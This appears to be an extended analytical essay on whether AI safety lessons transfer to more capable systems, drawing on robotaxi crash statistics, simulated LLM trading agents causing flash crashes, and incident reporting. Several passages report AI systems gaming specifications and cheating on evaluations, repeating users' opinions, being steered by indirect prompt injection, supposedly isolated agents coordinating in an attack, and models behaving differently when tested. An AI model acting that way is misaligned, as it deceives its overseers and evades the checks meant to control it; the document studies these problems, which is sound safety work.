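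Some differences between Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes could make Waymo look safer than it is. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and people are less likely to be hurt at low speeds. Robotaxis also travel empty between trips, and no one was in the car in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags in its cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

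The human benchmark is an average that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car can beat it without driving as well as a careful, sober person. Teoh and colleagues think it is legitimate to compare cars with either the average driver or a careful one, but researchers lack mileage data for careful drivers alone.

Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. By Waymo's account, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

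None of these checks is fully independent. Teoh and colleagues judged each crash themselves, but they took the mileage from Waymo and most of the crash descriptions from the companies that operated the cars. Their sample also included only three cyclist crashes, too few to show whether cyclists are safer around these cars. It put Waymo's rate 19% above the human one, with an interval from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. The evidence that cyclists are safer therefore comes mainly from Waymo's larger data set, which has 9 cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65. If those figures are right, the cars have not protected their passengers at the expense of people outside, which was one worry about them.

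Still, researchers found large reductions whether they used police reports, insurance claims or their own reading of the crash descriptions. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars already improve safety where they operate.

### The size of the payoff

Waymo's figures imply that over 271.3 million miles, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, including 55 fewer serious or fatal ones. In an earlier update, when the fleet was driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. These estimates assume that a human would otherwise have driven the same distance, but some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and trips without passengers add traffic. Still, because their injury-crash rate is 82% lower, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven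 mile they replaced to have as many injury crashes.

The benefit is small next to the total, because Americans drive over 3 trillion miles a year. Cheaper technology may prevent more harm for now. Automatic emergency braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent about one crash in eight if every car had it. Robotaxis with Waymo's record would have to drive about 15% of all miles to achieve as much. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, likewise expected driver assistance to do much more for safety in the short term, since manufacturers can put it in all their cars. He said this in a discussion published as *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021).

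### Other companies

Waymo's crash record is a poor guide to its competitors' safety. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise had significantly more. The samples were small, about one million driverless miles for Waymo and about 750,000 for Cruise. But both companies drove in the same city under the same reporting rules, so the law alone can't explain the difference.

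Crash rates aren't available for most other operators. Teoh and colleagues found 53 crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, ten of which a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Without Zoox's mileage, nobody can tell whether ten is high for the distance driven.

Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies with the mix among human drivers. If automation prevents more crashes at intersections than elsewhere, for example, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. The mix fits the pattern in Waymo's crash rates. But a company could halve or double its crashes of every type without changing the mix, so this method cannot show which operators are safe.

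### Why deaths are hard to compare

Human drivers in the United States cause so few deaths per mile that a fleet needs an enormous distance to show it does better. Kalra and Paddock worked out how far in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND. If deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, that chance must be at most 5% for a fleet that only matches them. This gives:

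n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo added 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would cover the distance in less than a year and a half.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the threshold, which applies only to a fleet with no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and fell into the road. Another car then ran over the motorcyclist and drove away. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

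The figure of 1.09 also differs from Waymo's statistics because it is based on people killed on all American roads, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes on city streets. If two cars collide and one person dies, the crash adds one death but two vehicles in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six vehicles in fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo had only one, that would be fairly strong evidence that its rate is lower, while two would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

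Even this benchmark is rough, because it includes faster roads, where crashes are more likely to kill. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone, so it reports them together with serious injuries. Combining them is reasonable, but serious injuries are an imperfect guide to deaths if automated cars fail in different ways from people. The software also keeps changing, so miles driven by a 2023 version are weak evidence about a fault that engineers introduced in 2026.

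### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going.

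That was a failure of perception, but design decisions made it fatal. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting, because engineers wanted to avoid hard braking after false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

The company relied on a human operator to catch such mistakes, and she was looking at her phone. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe treat the crash as an example of unsafe exploration, since Uber was collecting data on public roads with a system it expected to make mistakes. They note that managers could check recordings of their operators but "rarely did so". The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors and traced them to the company's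 safety culture. Raji and Dobbe wrongly say that the board named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause.

A car travelling at 40 miles per hour covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and can stop in about 23 metres with firm braking. The car faced no trolley-type dilemma, because it needed only to slow down for whatever was in the road.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked but struck her too. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and lost track of the woman underneath. The car pulled over to clear the road, as its designers intended after a minor crash, dragging her about 20 feet.

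Pulling over is usually a sensible safeguard. In Russell and colleagues' terms, the rule depended on the assumption that nobody was under the car, which was false in this case. Both perception and design contributed to the failure. The car did not have to choose between victims, and staying where it was would have avoided the second injury.

One crash ended Cruise's driverless service because of what the company told regulators. Its early crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended its permits that month, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. Cruise's lack of candour could have kept regulators from learning that its other cars might also drag someone, though it did not cause the woman's injuries.

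### Robotaxis and school buses, 2025

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo stopping beside such a bus and then driving around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymos had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, and that some of these incidents happened after Waymo had changed its software. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars in December, and the NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026.

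Waymo's recall notice described cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then went on too early. This suggests a flaw in how the cars were designed to behave more than a failure to see the bus, although Waymo said that the Atlanta car had approached from an angle that made the lights and stop sign hard to see. The repeated violations also raise a question about Waymo as an organisation, because its first fix did not work and the school district discovered this with the cameras on its buses. The cars could have waited, so these cases did not involve a choice about whom to harm.

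None of the 19 passes caused a crash, so Waymo's injury statistics don't include them. A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still repeat a mistake that might kill a child. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus endangers the children on one street, but because the same software drives the whole fleet, any of its cars could make the same mistake.

### Where the safety methods came from

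No company has published a comparison of its crash rate with and without a particular safety method, so nobody can say how many of the 841 crashes each method prevented. Waymo's injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections and by 97% where no other vehicle was involved, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%. In most of the front-to-rear collisions in the IIHS study, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from a driver who is always sober, watches the road and keeps to the speed limit. Much of the gain may come from those habits. People knew they were safe long before anyone studied machine learning, and the hard part was building a machine that could drive competently enough to have them.

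Engineers can use simulation to test how well self-driving software avoids crashes, without waiting for real ones. For *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), engineers simulated what would have happened if trained operators had not taken over from the software when they saw danger. The 6.1 million miles of driving were enough to reveal moderate or large changes in the rate of minor collisions, because these are much more frequent than severe ones. Waymo also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results depend on how realistically the simulation represents other road users, and they come from the company whose product is being tested.

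Simulation helps most with situations that engineers have thought of. Koopman's team found that a widely used vision system could miss people in high-visibility clothing, even when they filled much of the image. He notes that small populations, such as wheelchair users, seldom appear in randomly collected data. Engineers can simulate wheelchair users easily enough once they realize the data leaves them out.

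Formal distance rules cover a whole class of situations at once. Mobileye's rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), define the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction as:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to react, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* during that time. The first two terms are the distance it covers before braking. The third is its braking distance if it brakes at no less than *b*, and the last is the distance the front car covers if it brakes as hard as possible, at *B*. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

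The 45-metre gap for two cars at 20 metres per second assumes that the rear car holds its speed during its reaction time. If it might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that time, the gap must be 56.5 metres. If worn tyres also cut its braking from 4 metres per second squared to 3, the gap must be about 77 metres.

If these assumptions hold, the formula guarantees that the rear car will not hit the front one. It does not protect a car that fails to detect what is ahead, as Uber's did. RSS is the closest of these methods to academic AI research, since two of its three inventors, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, were professors of computer science. But Waymo's crash record is not evidence for RSS without some sign that Waymo's cars rely on it.

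A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer lists the hazards, sets a limit for each and shows that the system meets it. Other people then look for gaps. To make such a case, Uber would have had to explain why a lone operator would stay alert for hours. The method came from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. Academics helped adapt it to self-driving cars, and Koopman was the main technical contributor to UL 4600, a 2020 standard for judging safety cases. He complained in 2021 that many developers would not commit to following their own industry's safety standards. Waymo says that it prepares a safety case before it releases a driverless system and that independent reviewers assess the process.

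Academic AI research contributed least to incident reporting, which regulators created. Without the Standing General Order, Teoh and colleagues would have had no national set of crash reports to read, and Cruise would have had no federal reporting duty to break. The data still need a lot of work. The 1,692 records covered only 977 incidents, because some were duplicates or updates, and companies had redacted parts of nearly every description. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers, which should reduce trivial reports. Teoh and colleagues also want every operator to report its mileage by month and location, so that researchers can calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

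## Do the lessons carry over to more capable systems?

Makers of self-driving cars borrowed the safety case from nuclear power and offshore oil, so a safety method can be useful for a technology it wasn't made for. Supporters of near-term work need a more specific claim, that lessons from one generation of AI help with a more capable one. Nobody can yet test this on a system that could overpower its makers. But the language-model agents of 2026 are far more capable than the trading programs of 2010 or the office robot that Amodei and colleagues imagined in 2016, so researchers can check how well the earlier lessons have lasted. A problem can carry over without its solution, and the record for problems is very different from the record for solutions.

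### Interacting agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the 2010 flash crash to illustrate feedback loops, which even simple programs can produce. In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until they had raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. A flash crash is distinctive for its speed, and competition pushes firms to use programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them. The paper also raises the same concern as the Bank of England about shared models, since a vast number of seemingly different agents might run on the same few language models.

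*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats the flash crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, in which, for example, AI takes over paid work until people can't afford what they need to survive. The crash does show that automation adopted slowly can fail suddenly, but it is a poor guide to the rest of this scenario. The paper acknowledges that the crash killed no one and did not reduce human autonomy. Prices also recovered within half an hour, and nothing comparable would restore an economy that had stopped needing workers.

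Other researchers have drawn practical proposals from the crash. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that a crash in markets where AI assistants negotiate and trade for their users could spill over into the ordinary economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for such markets. Automatic monitors would look for warning signs, such as a rapid increase in transactions between agents or one group of agents taking over a resource. Responses could range from charging particular agents more per transaction to pausing all non-essential activity. After a halt, full operation would resume only once the anomaly had been diagnosed and, if necessary, fixed. That is stricter than the stock market's rules, under which most pauses end after a fixed time.

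*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* comes closest to testing whether the problem and its remedies carry over, though only in simulation. The experimenters gave three language models 300 shares of a stock and showed them its recent prices. In half the cases, they added an unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the headline, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, all three sold all or nearly all of their shares. When only the price had changed, Luna did nothing, while DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if its shares had already lost money.

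The experimenters then ran a simulated market with agents that followed these patterns and made a decision every four minutes. Without agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 200 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash, which the experimenters define as a fall of at least 5%, in 92% of runs. With 300 or more, it caused one in every run. In a typical run the price recovered within minutes, as in 2010. No agent broke its rule. Each sold its holding once, which would hardly have moved the price, but together they sold faster than other traders could buy.

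The table shows the average of the deepest falls in price with 400 DeepSeek agents, under different safeguards.

| Safeguard | Fake headline | Moderate sell program | Sell program like the one in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no agents present | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| The price bands and pauses that US exchanges use | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| A fast freeze on new orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
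| Limits on each agent's losses and holdings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| A second source for every headline | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The price bands that US exchanges adopted after 2010 did little. They move with the average price of the past five minutes, and the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the bands fell along with the price and trading did not pause in any of the 300 runs with the fake headline. The fast freeze is a more sensitive version of the same idea. It blocks new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three times its normal variation within one minute, and it doesn't wait for a language model to decide anything. But it causes false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it blocked orders an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents.

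The design of the loss limits mattered even more. In the table, an agent that loses 3% of a full position has to stop trading. Many human investors instead use a stop-loss order, which sells the shares once the price falls to a set level. When the experimenters gave the agents stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits. Copying this familiar safeguard without testing it would have made the crash much worse.

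The simulation can't show how likely such a crash is. It has one asset, very simple agents and a fairly thin market, and it would take more agents to crash a deeper one. Timing also matters. When each agent made decisions on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after the headline in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did in 97%. Real firms were also more cautious than the simulated investors. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly.

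Breeden said that the Bank was experimenting with simulations, alongside other institutions, to find out which features of an agent's design could lead to herding. She raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was warning that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity.

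### Where the market analogy breaks down

Exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades after the 2010 crash, but many things an AI agent might do can't be undone, such as publishing private records or wiping the only copy of a database. A pause can only prevent further damage. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* proposes some measures that would take effect earlier, such as limiting how many agents can interact or staggering their updates. A pause also helps only if people use it well. In 2003 an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

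An exchange can also halt trading at a single point, its matching engine, which pairs buyers' orders with sellers'. When CME paused its engine for five seconds, trading in E-minis stopped for everyone. US shares trade on several exchanges, but these follow common rules and can halt together. AI agents that deal with one another across the internet have no such central system and often no common rules.

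In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe three settings that clarify this difference. In the simplest, one organisation governs all the agents and can change or stop any of them. In a federated setting, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment and agree on its rules. In an open environment, agents use public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. A stock market is closest to the federated setting. Reid and colleagues warn that governance that is adequate within one organisation doesn't carry over to the other settings, because the necessary controls are increasingly out of that organisation's reach. A circuit breaker is therefore much more promising on a company's own platform than on the open internet. *Distributional AGI Safety* partly avoids this problem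 by placing its circuit breakers inside a sandbox, a controlled environment for agents.

The third difference is that the trading programs of 2010 did not plan around the halt, though their owners could. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* suggests that autonomous agents would have more flexible ways to exploit an unstable market, and might even cause instability strategically. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages in the previous month's attack on Hugging Face, and that about 700 had joined in the attack. Safety engineers therefore can't assume that agents designed to act separately will do so. The simulated traders were closer to the programs of 2010, since they reacted to prices and news but did not coordinate or try to get around the freeze. The good results in the table may not hold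 for agents that do.

### Specification gaming

Both Russell and colleagues and Amodei and colleagues illustrated specification gaming with imaginary cleaning robots. In *Aligning Massive Models*, a talk to AI researchers, Steinhardt (2023) described a real experiment, run in a traffic simulator that civil engineers also use. A learning program controlled one self-driving car on a road full of human drivers. Its designers wanted the car to help everyone travel efficiently, so they rewarded the program for the average speed of all the cars.

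A small neural network learned to time its merge onto the highway so that other cars didn't have to slow down, and a somewhat larger one did this more smoothly. Beyond a certain size, the network learned to stop on the on-ramp, which kept other cars from joining and let those already on the highway go very fast. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars average 25 metres per second when they merge smoothly. If one car stands still and the other 19 drive at 30, the average rises to 28.5. Average journey time would have been a better measure than average speed because it counts the time a stopped car spends waiting. But with the smaller networks the two measures seemed to reward the same behaviour, so tests on those networks did not reveal the problem.

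Steinhardt saw a similar pattern in language models. Unlike smaller models, those with more than about 10 billion parameters tended to repeat a user's opinions back to them. The larger models also answered factual questions less accurately when the conversation suggested that the user was less educated.

By 2026 specification gaming was distorting the measurement of AI progress. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it found that the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR calls neither figure robust. Counting cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success gives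 the model credit for work it didn't do. The two figures differ by a factor of about 24, so for this model the treatment of cheating affects the result more than several ordinary generations of progress would.

The researchers of 2015 and 2016 were right that the problem would recur in more capable systems, but their remedies have a more mixed record. It is still good advice to reward the result someone wants, such as a clean floor, rather than an activity that usually leads to it. But someone still has to say what a good result is and check whether the system achieved it. A floor is easy to inspect, while a large piece of software or a research project may have faults that no one notices for months.

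Human feedback is the clearest example of a solution that did carry over. As far as Steinhardt knows, it began in research on how people and robots interact. For language models, it works in three steps:

- People write good answers to a set of questions, and developers train the model to imitate them.
- People rate some of the model's own answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings.
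- The language model practises on many more questions and learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

Developers need the second model because this kind of practice takes far more ratings than people could provide. The results were useful almost immediately. Steinhardt describes asking GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write a short story in French. The original version produced more writing exercises instead of a story. After developers trained it on human feedback, it began the story, even though the feedback was in English.

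The method also introduced a new stated goal of getting a high rating. A model can earn one by answering well or by convincing the rater that it has. Steinhardt expected this problem to get worse, because more capable models would have more ways to raise their scores. He cited research in which a measured reward keeps rising with further optimisation while the result people want improves at first and then declines. For example, suppose *x* is how hard a system optimises, the measured reward is 10*x* and the true value is 10*x* − *x*². The true value peaks at 25 when *x* is 5 and falls to zero when *x* is 10, while the measured reward doubles from 50 to 100. A developer who could check the true value now and then would know when to stop, but checking it requires solving scalable oversight, which Amodei and colleagues had listed as a separate problem.

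### Unusual and adversarial inputs

In 2013 researchers discovered that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. The main defence that followed, adversarial training, trains the classifier on the worst such changes that its developers can find. In mathematical terms, they look for weights θ that minimise the average, over many pictures, of

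max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the size of δ is at most ε

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, δ is the change an attacker makes, and L measures how wrong the classifier is. The limit ε keeps the change small, so the correct label stays the same. Even for image classifiers, this defence works only partly. In 2024 the best classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, still got about a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong.

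The formula is hard to apply to language models. A person can change every word of a request and keep its meaning, so there is no obvious ε. There is usually no single correct answer y either. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned about this narrow focus on small changes. Many of the most precise results from those years have little bearing on chatbots.

Testing each defence with attacks designed for its weaknesses has proved more useful. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did this to nine recent defences for image classifiers, completely defeating six and partly defeating a seventh. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues tested 13 others in the same way. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used this approach on 12 defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of the 12 had found attack success rates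 close to zero.

The old lesson therefore still applied, but many people who built the new defences had tested them against existing attacks rather than against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. Nicholas Carlini took part in the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies and also co-authored *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. In this case, the lesson seems to have carried over partly because a few experienced people moved to the new problem.

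One defence did better in 2025. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained separate classifiers to screen what users send to a model and what the model replies. In an automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%. Separate detectors had a poor record with images, but the attackers in those studies could often inspect the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested that developers might be able to defend a system if outsiders can only send it queries. A company that runs its own model can also limit those queries and close suspicious accounts. None of these defences is possible once a developer has published a model's weights.

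Agents face a harder version of the problem because they read material from strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an agent will read. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* cites tests showing that this still works on models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations. The paper also reports its own tests with real hoaxes, including a false report that hackers sent from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. When the message named Barack Obama, Gemini sold its shares in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the message a hoax. With "the President" in place of his name, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently remembered this famous hoax without learning how to judge a new one, so a test that used only the original wording would have made it look far more robust than it was.

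Comparing sources, an idea from research on cars, may be more useful here. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that a self-driving car could compare the images from its several cameras and notice when an altered one doesn't fit the others. Requiring a second source for a headline uses the same principle, and in the simulation it completely prevented the crash that the fake headline would have caused. The check depends on the sources being independent, because a news site that copies another adds no new evidence. When the check failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the market still crashed in at least 80% of runs.

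### Incident reports and safety cases

Institutions might carry over better than technical methods, because a duty to report accidents doesn't depend on how a machine works. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that software safety methods will carry over to machine learning, and point out that methods for electromechanical hardware did not generalise to software. But accident investigation still worked after that change. The NTSB, which investigated crashes before cars and planes had much software, was able to find out why Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg.

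California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, though the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Experience with self-driving cars suggests that the injury threshold is too high. Waymos in Austin illegally passed school buses without causing any crashes, and a rule that covered only injuries would have missed this dangerous fault.

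Crash reports became much more useful once Waymo published its mileage. The equivalent for AI agents might be the number of tasks they perform, broken down by task type and the agents' permissions. Without such figures, an increase in failure reports could mean that agents fail more often, that more people use them or that companies have become more honest.

Honest reporting is harder to ensure for AI agents than for cars. A crash on a public road usually has witnesses, but when an agent misbehaves inside a company's computers, the company may have the only records. Cruise's early reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, even though the crash happened on a city street. Regulators who copy the reporting rules for cars would probably also need the right to inspect companies' records.

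Finance already has some suitable rules. Besides the US pre-trade checks, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* points to EU rules that require firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. But the paper reviews 15 academic trading-agent designs, and none describes a way to halt trading without first waiting for a language model. The paper also cites a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. In these cases the solution exists and would probably work, but the people building or using the new systems have not adopted it.

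Safety cases for advanced AI are at an earlier stage. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues set out several kinds of argument that a developer could make. The simplest is that a model is not capable of causing a catastrophe. Another is that the developer's controls would stop a model that tried to cause one. Each argument may be sound for one model and fail for the next. Reid and colleagues note that some ways of overseeing agents rely on properties of current models that may not last. A written safety case can help because the developer has to state such assumptions, which lets a reviewer check whether they are still true.

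The form of the argument carries over to more capable systems more easily than the evidence does. Kalra and Paddock's formula for cars also applies to any rare, random failure. To be 95% confident that a model fails disastrously in fewer than one in ten million tasks, a developer would need about 30 million tasks without such a failure. The test tasks would also have to resemble real ones, and the model would have to behave the same way in both. Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real use. A car maker can usually rule this out by looking at crashes on the road, but checking a more capable model this way could mean letting a catastrophe happen.

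### When solutions carry over

The problems in all four cases reappeared in more capable systems. The solutions that still worked had three things in common. They acted on something people could observe without relying on the model, such as a price, a holding or the number of queries from an account. Someone, such as a broker or a company running its own model, had the authority to enforce them. And someone had retested them on the new systems. The market pause did little until the experimenters made it more sensitive, and the loss limit helped only when it stopped agents from trading instead of making them sell. Human feedback works best where people can tell a good answer from a convincing one, which is also the only case where it meets the first condition.

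Methods for finding failures have lasted better than methods for preventing them. Testing a defence against an attacker who understands it was as useful for language models in 2025 as for image classifiers in 2018, but few of the defences survived.

This affects how to estimate *t*, the share of the value of long-horizon research that near-term work achieves through transfer. Let *q* be the chance that a problem recurs in more capable systems, and *s* the chance that today's solution still works if it does. Even a failed solution has some value if it warns researchers what to expect. Let *f* be the value of that warning, as a fraction of the value of a working solution. Then, if long-horizon research would have produced a working solution:

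t = q × (s + (1 − s) × f)

For instance, if *q* is 0.9, *s* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.1, then *t* is about 0.25. Someone who took the problem's recurrence as proof of transfer might estimate *t* at 0.9.

These cases can't provide a value of *s* for a system able to overpower its makers, because people could still stop every system in them. But they do suggest which way *s* would move. Solutions did worst when someone was deliberately trying to defeat them, as attackers were with language-model defences. A very capable system that opposed its operators would also be trying to defeat their defences, and the operators might not get to test those defences first.

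## Does near-term work bring in people, money and attention, or only move them?

A safety method can work on today's systems, carry over to stronger ones and still achieve very little if a company would have developed it a few months later anyway. Counts of safety researchers can overstate how many people have joined the field if some have only renamed their old work. If the public and governments have limited attention for AI's dangers, work on present harms might draw some of it away from existential risk, or the reverse.

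### Research that companies would do anyway

Few customers will buy a product that keeps failing, so companies have to make AI reliable before they can sell it. Critch, who wrote *ARCHES* with Krueger, concludes that research on robustness to changing conditions (the problem Amodei and colleagues call distributional shift) mostly helps companies release AI products sooner. Critch argues that robustness has never been especially neglected in the history of automation, and that "myopic commercial incentives" will keep it from becoming neglected.

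Suppose a safeguard would prevent 100 injuries a year, and academic researchers finish it one year before the manufacturer's own engineers would have. The researchers have prevented 100 injuries in total, because from the second year on the manufacturer would have had the safeguard without them. The counterfactual effect is the yearly benefit multiplied by the number of years gained.

This example assumes the product is already on the market. If the maker is waiting for the safeguard before it sells anything, the research brings forward the whole product, with all its good and bad effects. Getting robotaxis sooner could be good. By Waymo's mileage and crash figures for mid-2026, keeping its cars off the road for a year would mean about 620 more injury crashes. But a year's delay could be valuable for an AI system that might escape its makers' control, because people would have more time to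 prepare.

Critch assumes that a company releases a product once it reaches a certain level of reliability, so better research brings the release forward without making the released product more reliable. A company might instead weigh reliability against usefulness. Suppose both start at 40 points and rise by 10 points a year, and a new method adds 10 points of reliability at once. A company that requires 60 points of reliability then releases its product after one year instead of two, with the same reliability. A company that requires a combined score of 120 releases it after a year and a half instead of two, with a reliability of 65 instead of 60. Critch thinks reliability matters so much in these decisions that one can roughly ignore everything else.

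The gap between Waymo's and Cruise's crash rates in San Francisco suggests that companies don't share one safety standard. Better methods might have made the less careful companies' cars safer, unless those companies had used the methods only to launch earlier.

Critch scored ten research areas on how much they help prevent an existential catastrophe, and on how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. He calls the scores entirely subjective. The table shows eight of the areas, with scores out of 10.

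| Research area | Help with existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changing conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Training several agents together | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
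| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch does not favour long-horizon research over near-term work in these scores. He rates fairness and accountability, which matter for systems in use today, well above agent foundations, the abstract theory of agents and their decisions. He gives his lowest scores to areas whose results will mostly help companies sell products. Preference learning fits that description best so far. Training on human feedback made language models far more useful to customers, so companies had strong reason to develop the method themselves.

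### Harms that companies do not pay for

The argument is much weaker when a harm falls on people other than the company and its customers. A self-driving car that brakes hard for plastic bags annoys its passengers, so the maker will want to fix it. A trading firm that contributes to a market-wide crash bears only part of the loss. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would reduce the expected losses from crashes by $100 million, including $5 million of the firm's own losses. Buying it would leave the firm $5 million worse off, although everyone together would gain $90 million.

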